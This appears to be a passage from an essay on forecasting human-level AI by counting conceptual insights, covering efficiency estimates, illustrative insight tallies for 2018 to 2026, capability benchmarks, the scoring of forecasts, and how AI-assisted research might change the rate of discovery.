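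Epoch AI's essay also reports the results of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and co-authors, and of a 2025 analysis by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker. The main method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a 6-fold improvement in efficiency a year, while two alternatives give 10-fold and 20-fold. The essay's best guess is 10-fold. The table shows how long a further millionfold improvement would take at each of these rates. The millionfold figure is only an illustration, since nobody knows how much more efficient AI must become, if at all, to reach human level.

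| Estimate | Yearly gain | Stated range | Years to a millionfold gain | At either end of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | 1.5 to 64 | 12.6 | 34 to 3.3 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3 | 2 to 40 | 12.6 | 20 to 3.7 |
| *Rosetta Stone*, main method, 2025 | 6 | 2 to 50 | 7.7 | 20 to 3.5 |
| Epoch AI's essay | 10 | 2 to 50 | 6.0 | 20 to 3.5 |
| MIRI, 2025 | 20 | 2 to 200 | 4.6 | 20 to 2.6 |

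The last two ranges are 80% intervals and the others are 95% intervals. The first range is wider than in the original paper because Epoch AI uses a later calculation with updated data.

All the ranges overlap, mainly because there is so little data. Companies often don't disclose how much computation they used, and few tests stay useful for long. In an extreme example from Epoch AI's essay, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training computation. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year. In their 2024 statistical model, Ho and colleagues assume that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given time, and Whitfill has argued that this could make their estimate far too high or too low.

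The estimates also measure different things. Ho and colleagues' estimate covers only pre-training, while MIRI's also includes later stages such as training for reasoning. MIRI measures catch-up progress, which is how quickly the training computation needed to match an existing model's performance falls. Developers can reduce this computation by distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. In one early case, the small model kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training computation. This is a large efficiency gain, but a forecast of human-level AI should give it little weight because it doesn't help developers build a model better than the best existing one.

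Even a correct estimate might not measure ideas. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so a 10-fold yearly gain would make it about a million times as efficient. Epoch AI's essay says design changes can't easily explain this and attributes most of the improvement to better data, including text written by other models. It adds that capabilities rose over the past year without much growth in training computation, which the scale-dependent advances can't easily explain either. Some data improvements come from new ideas about filtering or generating text, but others come from the billions of dollars that companies now spend on data, and an insight count is supposed to exclude spending.

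### Can ideas and computing power be separated?

Counting insights assumes that ideas and computing power contribute separately to progress. The standard efficiency estimates make a similar assumption. As *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains, they treat capability as the quality of the algorithms, *A*, multiplied by the training computation, *T*, and attribute to *A* any improvement that *T* doesn't explain.

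The paper argues that the results of Gundlach and colleagues rule this model out, and offers an extreme alternative:

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

Here better algorithms help only if there is enough computing power to use them. With *A* at 100 and *T* at 10, capability is 10 × 10, or 100. Doubling *A* changes nothing, while doubling *T* raises capability to 400. But if *T* is 200, capability is 100 × 200, or 20,000, and doubling *A* doubles it. Because the effect of the same improvement in algorithms depends on the computing power available, no single number describes what the idea contributed.

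The historical record may exaggerate this dependence. The paper suggests that researchers may have produced algorithms suited to large scales because computing power was growing. If it stopped growing, they might look for ideas that help at a fixed scale, as *Rethinking LLM Advancement* also expects. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the importance of scale-dependent algorithms as weak evidence against using past progress to predict future progress. The evidence does seem weak while training runs keep growing, but a forecast covering several decades has to allow for that growth stopping.

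*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) makes the best-known argument for putting computing power first. Sutton describes a pattern across 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge into a system, which helps at first but later holds back progress. A more general method then overtakes it by using far more computation. The program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. Go followed the same course 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and other features.

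Sutton's argument is about which ideas last, and it doesn't show that AI can progress without ideas. People had to invent both search and learning, the two methods he says seem to scale indefinitely. In *A Better Lesson*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that people were still using their ingenuity, only on different parts of the work. A convolutional network can recognise an object anywhere in an image because people designed it to, and learning this from examples would make training many times more expensive. People also choose the architecture, label the data and plan the training.

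Brooks is right that the ideas haven't disappeared, but Sutton's pattern still suggests that an idea's weight should depend on how well it performs with much more computing power than its inventors had. A 1990 list weighted by immediate results would have ranked hand-built knowledge about speech and vision highly, though researchers later discarded most of it.

Sutton himself doesn't think current methods only need more computing power. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* introduces the laboratory the two men founded to build agents that keep learning from their own experience.

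Computing power also affects which ideas people have. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that most clever innovations would never have happened if computation had stayed at the same price, because researchers would have tried fewer things and, short of computing power, turned to small hand-made adjustments with no lasting value. If so, the historical rate of discovery already includes the effect of cheaper computers, even in an unweighted count, and a forecaster can't assume that ideas would have appeared at the same rate without them.

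### What efficiency weights leave out

An efficiency gain compares how much computing power two systems need to reach the same level of performance, but sometimes the older system can't reach it. No amount of computing power would let Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, translate a sentence, so an advance that made translation possible has no finite efficiency gain over it. Where the older system can perform the task, the measured gain still depends on the performance level chosen. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress* notes that easy targets make algorithmic improvements look small, because early models can reach them with a little more computing power. Hard targets make algorithms seem to explain almost all of the improvement. Most of the insights since 1945 have no measured weight, because nobody has tested them on a task that later systems also attempted.

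Efficiency gains on different tasks also don't multiply. If efficiency improves tenfold in translation, tenfold in programming and tenfold in mathematics, adding the logarithms of the three gains would imply a thousandfold improvement, even though no system has become a thousand times as efficient at anything.

Other advances have benefits besides reducing the number of operations needed for training. FlashAttention saves time and energy, and several of the changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested mainly make training more stable. Developers couldn't train the largest models without dividing them among many chips. Learning from human feedback makes a model more useful without making pre-training more efficient. By one estimate, training a model to reason improves its results on some tests as much as a roughly tenfold increase in pre-training computation would, but each answer then takes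 much more computation. Weighting advances by training efficiency alone would give some of these a weight near zero.

Weights are also unreliable when ideas work only in combination. A commenter on Hanson's post gave the example of the first nuclear bomb, which needed many small improvements. Each added nothing to the yield by itself, but together they raised it from zero to 22 kilotons.

Two AI ideas might improve a system tenfold together but do nothing separately. Removing either one from the finished system would lose the whole gain, so each would appear to be worth a factor of 10, and the pair a factor of 100. Yet each idea would appear worthless if it were tested by adding it alone to the old system.

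Gundlach and colleagues saw the first of these errors in their own results. By multiplying the separate gains, they predicted that a modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, but they measured 7.9 times. For the four improvements made since 2017, they predicted a gain of 3.55 times and measured 1.33. In logarithms, the separate weights add up to about one and a half times the measured total in the first case and more than four times in the second. They think an old component may perform worse in a modern system than in the one it was made for.

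A fairer weight would average an idea's contribution over every order in which researchers could have added the ideas. In the example of two ideas, each would get a factor of √10, or about 3.2, and the two factors would multiply to the correct total of 10. But this method requires training a separate system for every possible combination of ideas. Four ideas need 16 systems, and the 26 entries in the most detailed version of the path from recurrent networks to language models would need about 67 million. A more practical option is to measure a group of related ideas as a single block, without dividing the credit among them.

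## Testing the count and its forecast against events since 2018

The insight model's rate implies how many new insights should appear each year, so people can test the model before human-level AI exists. Metaculus, a website that collects and combines people's forecasts, asked whether the growth of conceptual AI insights would stay linear in 2019 (question 2920).

A single year is too short to show whether the rate of insights has changed. If insights arrive at random at an average of 2 a year, there is a 14% chance of four or more in any year. If the rate had just doubled to 4, there would still be a 24% chance of seeing two or fewer. Insights also take time to be recognized, which makes the count for a recent year even less reliable.

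Papers are much easier to count. Metaculus (2019) also asked how many AI papers would appear that year on arXiv, a website where researchers post their work. The median forecast from 42 forecasters was about 27,400 and the actual number was 27,050, though the question opened in August, more than halfway through the year. But the number of papers is a poor guide to what AI systems can do. According to *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, forecasters in that contest overestimated the number of relevant publications and underestimated progress on benchmarks.

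### A tally for 2018 to 2026

Counting over more years gives a better test if the compiler keeps the same threshold throughout. The table covers a longer period under two readings of "as significant as the LSTM". On the strict reading, an idea must have become a leading method across several areas of AI, as the LSTM did in speech, translation and text, while on the loose reading one area is enough. The entries are only an illustration based on one person's judgement, and someone else could easily add or remove half a dozen.

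| Year | Strict reading | Added by the loose reading |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Pre-trained transformer | |
| 2019 | | Planning with a learned model of a game |
| 2020 | Learning from examples in the prompt | Scaling laws; practical diffusion models, which make images by removing noise step by step; transformers for images; looking up documents while answering |
| 2021 | | Learning from captioned images; adapting a model through small added matrices; AlphaFold 2's network for protein structure; diffusion on compressed images; state-space layers, an alternative to attention |
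| 2022 | Reasoning written out in steps | Compute-optimal training; following instructions through human feedback; training on a model's own correct solutions; alternating reasoning with the use of tools; feedback from a model that applies written principles |
| 2023 | | Learning from preferences without a separate reward model; diffusion for robot movements |
| 2024 | Reinforcement learning for checkable answers | |
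| 2025 to October 2026 | | |
| **Total** | **4** | **21, including the strict entries** |

Whether the linear forecast passes depends on whether insights are counted loosely or strictly. At the invented rate of 2 a year, the forecast gives 17.5 insights for these eight and three-quarter years, with a standard deviation of about 4. The loose total of 21 is within one standard deviation of that. The strict total of 4 is too low to fit, since a steady process with that average would produce 4 or fewer only about once in 8,000 tries.

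The recognition lag can reverse both conclusions. If the lag averages 10 years, a compiler working now should expect to recognise only about 6 of the 17.5 insights, so a count of 4 is ordinary and 21 is far too high. If it averages 3 years, she should expect to recognise about 12, and neither count fits well.

A fairer test would count an earlier period by the same strict reading, which also avoids relying on an invented rate. For 2009 to 2017, the strict list might include attention, generative adversarial networks (in which one network learns to produce images that another can't tell from real ones), shortcuts past layers, diffusion, the transformer and learning from human feedback. That makes six insights, against four since 2018. If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap at least that wide in about three comparisons out of four. Adding dropout, the encoder-decoder design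 and two more would make it ten against four, and chance would still produce a gap at least that wide about one time in six. The strict list therefore gives no good evidence that the rate has changed, but only a very large change would have been detectable with so few insights.

Diffusion is in the earlier period because the first paper on it came out in 2015, although it produced few impressive images until 2020. Dating it to 2020, when its results became persuasive, would make the total five in each period.

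The loose list has a different problem. It has 16 entries from 2020 to 2022 and only three from the nearly four years since. Taken at face value, this means discovery collapsed while AI systems were improving very quickly. The recognition lag explains some of the drop. Secrecy probably explains some too, because an idea can't enter the list until somebody publishes enough detail for another team to use it. A company could be using an important technique from 2025 that nobody compiling the list will be able to date for years.

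Adding recent entries from a published list could also distort the comparison. BenchCouncil's *AI100* lists 100 top achievements from 2022 and 2023, and can include work that its compilers only expect to have an impact in the near future. BenchCouncil's list for 1950 to 2022 requires achievements to have already had significant impacts, so joining the two lists would create a jump in the count where they meet.

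For a proper test, a forecaster would keep her old list and the rule used to compile it unchanged, then ask compilers who don't know her forecast to apply the rule to each new period. They should wait at least five years before counting, and recount a sample of older years at the same time to see whether their standard has changed.

### The count beside measured capability

The model assumes that insights drive progress, so the count should rise as AI systems become more capable. If the two were unrelated, the count would be of little use, even if it were steady.

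Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score rose from 125.8 in March 2023 (GPT-4) to 142.3 in December 2024 (o1) and 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra). It rose 16.5 points in the first 21 months and almost 25 points, about 50% more, in the next 21. At a steady rate of two insights a year, each period would have produced the same number of insights, three or four.

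In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI dates the speed-up to April 2024. After that, the best score rose by roughly 15 points a year, about 90% faster than before. A later estimate, with data to September 2026, is 14 points a year. Scores differ slightly between editions of the index, but these revisions of a few tenths of a point are too small to explain the speed-up. Nobody knows whether a point at the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point lower down.

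METR's time horizons support the same conclusion. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then estimates the task length, in human time, at which an AI system succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts this horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. The horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. If insights arrived at 2 a year throughout, each was worth just under one doubling over the whole period and about two doublings since 2024.

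Those figures are uncertain. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, and later readings by other organisations give a doubling time of about four months. METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in March and put it at 16 hours or more, but considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The series therefore can't show whether the pace has changed again since the spring.

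A steady count couldn't have signalled the acceleration, because it grew at the same rate before and after 2024. The individual entries are slightly more informative. The strict list has one insight for 2024, reinforcement learning for reasoning, which many people would name as a cause of the speed-up. But the list has three other insights, and the count treats all four equally. OpenAI released the first version of o1 in September 2024, five months after Epoch AI's estimated turning point, so reinforcement learning for reasoning can't explain the earliest part of the speed-up unless that estimate is a little too early.

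The premise could still be true despite this evidence. Insights could have been larger since 2024, or the extra progress could have come from more computing power and data, which an insight count deliberately leaves out. A better test would compare the yearly count with gains in algorithmic efficiency, which are supposed to exclude the effect of computing power. If the count is valid, years with more insights should tend to come before years with larger efficiency gains. There are only eight complete years from 2018 to 2025, so the correlation would need to be above about 0.7 to pass the usual 5% significance test. A longer record would help, but efficiency estimates for older systems are scarce.

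Forecasters who start from measured capability can at least revise their forecasts as it changes. AI Futures, which produced the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, originally used METR's time horizons to predict an "Automated Coder". It defines this as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group says its modelling has improved, its dates are now slightly earlier and it plans regular revisions.

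The insight model doesn't use capability as an input, so its forecast moves the other way. The settings that roughly reproduced Epoch AI's figures for the model (a count-to-rate ratio of 50 years in 2018 and a Pareto exponent of 0.167) gave a 3.5% chance of human-level AI by 2030. If human-level AI doesn't arrive by the end of 2026 and the count keeps growing steadily, the chance that it arrives in the remaining four years drops to about 1%.

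### Scoring the forecast

Epoch AI lists the probability of AGI by 2030 as 4% under the insight model and 29% on Metaculus as of October 2022. Once the outcome is known, we can compare the two forecasts by dividing the probability one assigned to that outcome by the probability the other assigned to it.

The chance of AGI by 2030 is 4% in the insight model and 29% on Metaculus. If AGI arrives by then, Metaculus does better by a factor of 29 ÷ 4, or about 7. If it doesn't, an outcome with a 96% chance in the insight model and 71% on Metaculus, the insight model does better by a factor of only 96 ÷ 71, or about 1.35. Someone who trusted both equally at the start should give the insight model 12% of her trust if AGI arrives and 57% if it doesn't.

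The gap is lopsided because a forecaster who says 4% can lose much more than they can gain. Forecasting contests often score a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome. By this measure, the insight model would lose about 2.0 points if AGI arrives by 2030 and gain about 0.3 if it doesn't, so it has the better expected score only if the true chance of arrival by then is below roughly 13%. The model also can't build up a lead by being right about 2031, 2032 and so on, because those outcomes overlap almost completely, since if AGI has not arrived by 2031, it had not arrived by 2030 either.

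The absence of AGI by 2025 is only weak evidence for the model. Metaculus gave a 10% chance of arrival by then, and the model's illustrative settings give about 2%, so the likelihood ratio favors the model by a factor of about 1.09.

Metaculus is a reasonable rival but not an outstanding one. In a review of its AI questions, Metaculus says its forecasts robustly beat naive baselines. It rejects a claim that they were close to chance, arguing that a Brier score of 0.207 is not equivalent to a coin flip. (The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the result, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and always saying 50% gives 0.25.) Other assessments are less favorable. In the tournament on AI progress, the average log score (higher is better) was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all resolved Metaculus questions of the same type. *An examination of Metaculus resolved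 AI predictions* found that questions in the site's separate AI section had a median of 12 predictions a quarter of the way through their lifetime, compared with 39 for other questions.

These records also cover only questions that had already resolved, usually within a few years. Epoch AI notes that the accuracy of Metaculus users on long-term questions about AI is unclear. The 29% came from 314 forecasters who could read one another's comments and the same news, so it is weaker evidence than 314 independent opinions would be.

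If AGI arrives in 2029, the insight model would score poorly, but the list behind it might still be excellent. With a count-to-rate ratio of 50 years in 2018, an 11-year wait implies that researchers had already found 82% of the insights. A forecaster who used the same list and guessed 82% would have named the right year. Her forecast would be more accurate than the model's only because she made a different assumption about how many insights were missing.

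A good score wouldn't validate the list either. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2030, a list of the wrong advances with made-up dates would have scored just as well if combined with a pessimistic enough exponent, and so would a guess of 4% made without any list. Arrival dates can discredit the list, rate and guess together, but they can't show which one was wrong. The list needs its own tests, such as whether two compilers agree and whether its entries come before measurable gains.

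All this assumes that people will agree on whether AGI has arrived. Epoch AI warns that the forecasts in its review don't all use the same definition of AGI. Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong records, gave a 28% chance that a system able to pass an adversarial Turing test would exist by 2030. In that test, a judge actively tries to tell the machine from a person, who in the team's version is in the top 5% of people and can consult experts. A system might pass in conversation and still be unable to run a research project. The insight model has no such test and assumes only that all the necessary insights will have been found when AGI arrives.

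The definition of AGI can move a forecast date by years, even on a single site. In July 2026, the Metaculus forecasts were August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. If both turned out to be right, two judges using different definitions could disagree at the end of 2030 about whether AGI had arrived, and they would pick different winners.

Because the scores are so lopsided, a small minority can decide the result. Suppose 100 judges vote on whether a system counts as AGI, and each scores the two forecasts by their own verdict. If 14 vote yes, Metaculus gets the better average score, even though the other 86 vote no. An insight forecaster therefore has more at stake in the definition than her rival. She should choose the test and the judges when she publishes the forecast, and include a rule for systems that pass on a technicality, such as one tuned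 to a single exam.

### When AI systems do the research

The record of discoveries since 1945 covers research that people did. AI systems now do some of the research, which could change the rate of discovery.

In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic says that its AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made those ratings. OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it has built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities. Help Net Security reports that over half of the successful tasks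 lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

AI's share of the work isn't enough to calculate how much it has sped up research. If people do as much research as before and AI adds enough to make up 26% of the total, output is 1 ÷ 0.74 times as large, an increase of 35%, assuming the AI-led work is as valuable as the rest. If AI has instead taken over work that people used to do, and they haven't found other useful research to do, output hasn't increased.

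The figure for code is even harder to convert. If writing code takes a quarter of the time in a research project and AI makes it five times as fast, the project still takes 80% as long as before. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the project would take 75% as long. The remaining time is spent choosing questions, waiting for experiments to run and working out what the results mean, and an insight probably depends more on those steps than on writing code.

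Independent evidence suggests that these other steps are still difficult for AI. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two cases are a very small sample, but they fit the pattern that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found more widely in software development. According to MIT Sloan's account of their work, AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but the number of releases by only 30%.

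Capability also shows no clear sign of accelerating further. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the best score on Epoch AI's index rose at about 16 points a year, close to the pace since 2024. Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, reads the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. This evidence could miss a recent acceleration, because Anthropic's figure of 26% is only from August and research done with that much help would take months to appear in a released model. Steady progress could also hide an acceleration if problems are getting harder at the same time. Even so, a forecaster who doubles her rate today is relying mainly on what AI companies say about themselves.

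In the invented example, researchers had found 150 of 300 insights by 2018 and were finding 2 more a year, which gave a date of 2093. At that rate, they would have found another 16 by the end of 2026, leaving 134. If the rate then doubled to 4 a year and stayed there, they would find the last one around 2060.

In the Pareto version, the effect depends on the exponent. The next table starts at the end of 2026 with a count-to-rate ratio of 58 years, which is the 2018 ratio of 50 years plus the eight years since. Doubling the rate cuts the ratio to 29 years.

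| Exponent *a* | Rate of discovery | Arrival by 2030 | Arrival by 2050 | Arrival by 2100 | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unchanged | 6% | 29% | 56% | 58 years |
| 1 | Doubled | 12% | 45% | 72% | 29 years |
| 0.167 | Unchanged | 1% | 6% | 13% | 3,600 years |
| 0.167 | Doubled | 2% | 10% | 19% | 1,800 years |

Doubling the rate always halves the median wait, but with the smaller exponent the median is still 1,800 years. Someone who thinks most of the insights are missing would need to expect the rate to far more than double before her forecast for this century changed much.

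If AI systems keep getting better at research, the rate might double repeatedly. Starting from 2 a year and doubling every five years, researchers would find the missing 134 insights in about 17 years. If 1,000 were missing, they would need about 31 years, compared with 500 years at a steady rate. Under continued acceleration, the forecast therefore depends much less on the guess at how many insights are missing and much more on the doubling time. The historical list can't provide an estimate of that doubling time, since it covers a period before AI could do the work. The pace would have to slow eventually, for example when experiments ran short of computing power.

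The list would also be slow to reveal a change. Suppose the rate doubled from 2 to 4 a year at the beginning of 2026, and someone compiled a new list at the beginning of 2031. With an average recognition lag of 3 years, she would find about ten insights from those five years, compared with about five if the rate had stayed at 2. With a lag of 10 years, she would find about four instead of two, and she would find at least four about one time in six even if the rate had not changed. AI systems might also produce mostly small improvements below the LSTM's level, in which case research could speed up a great deal without adding to the count.
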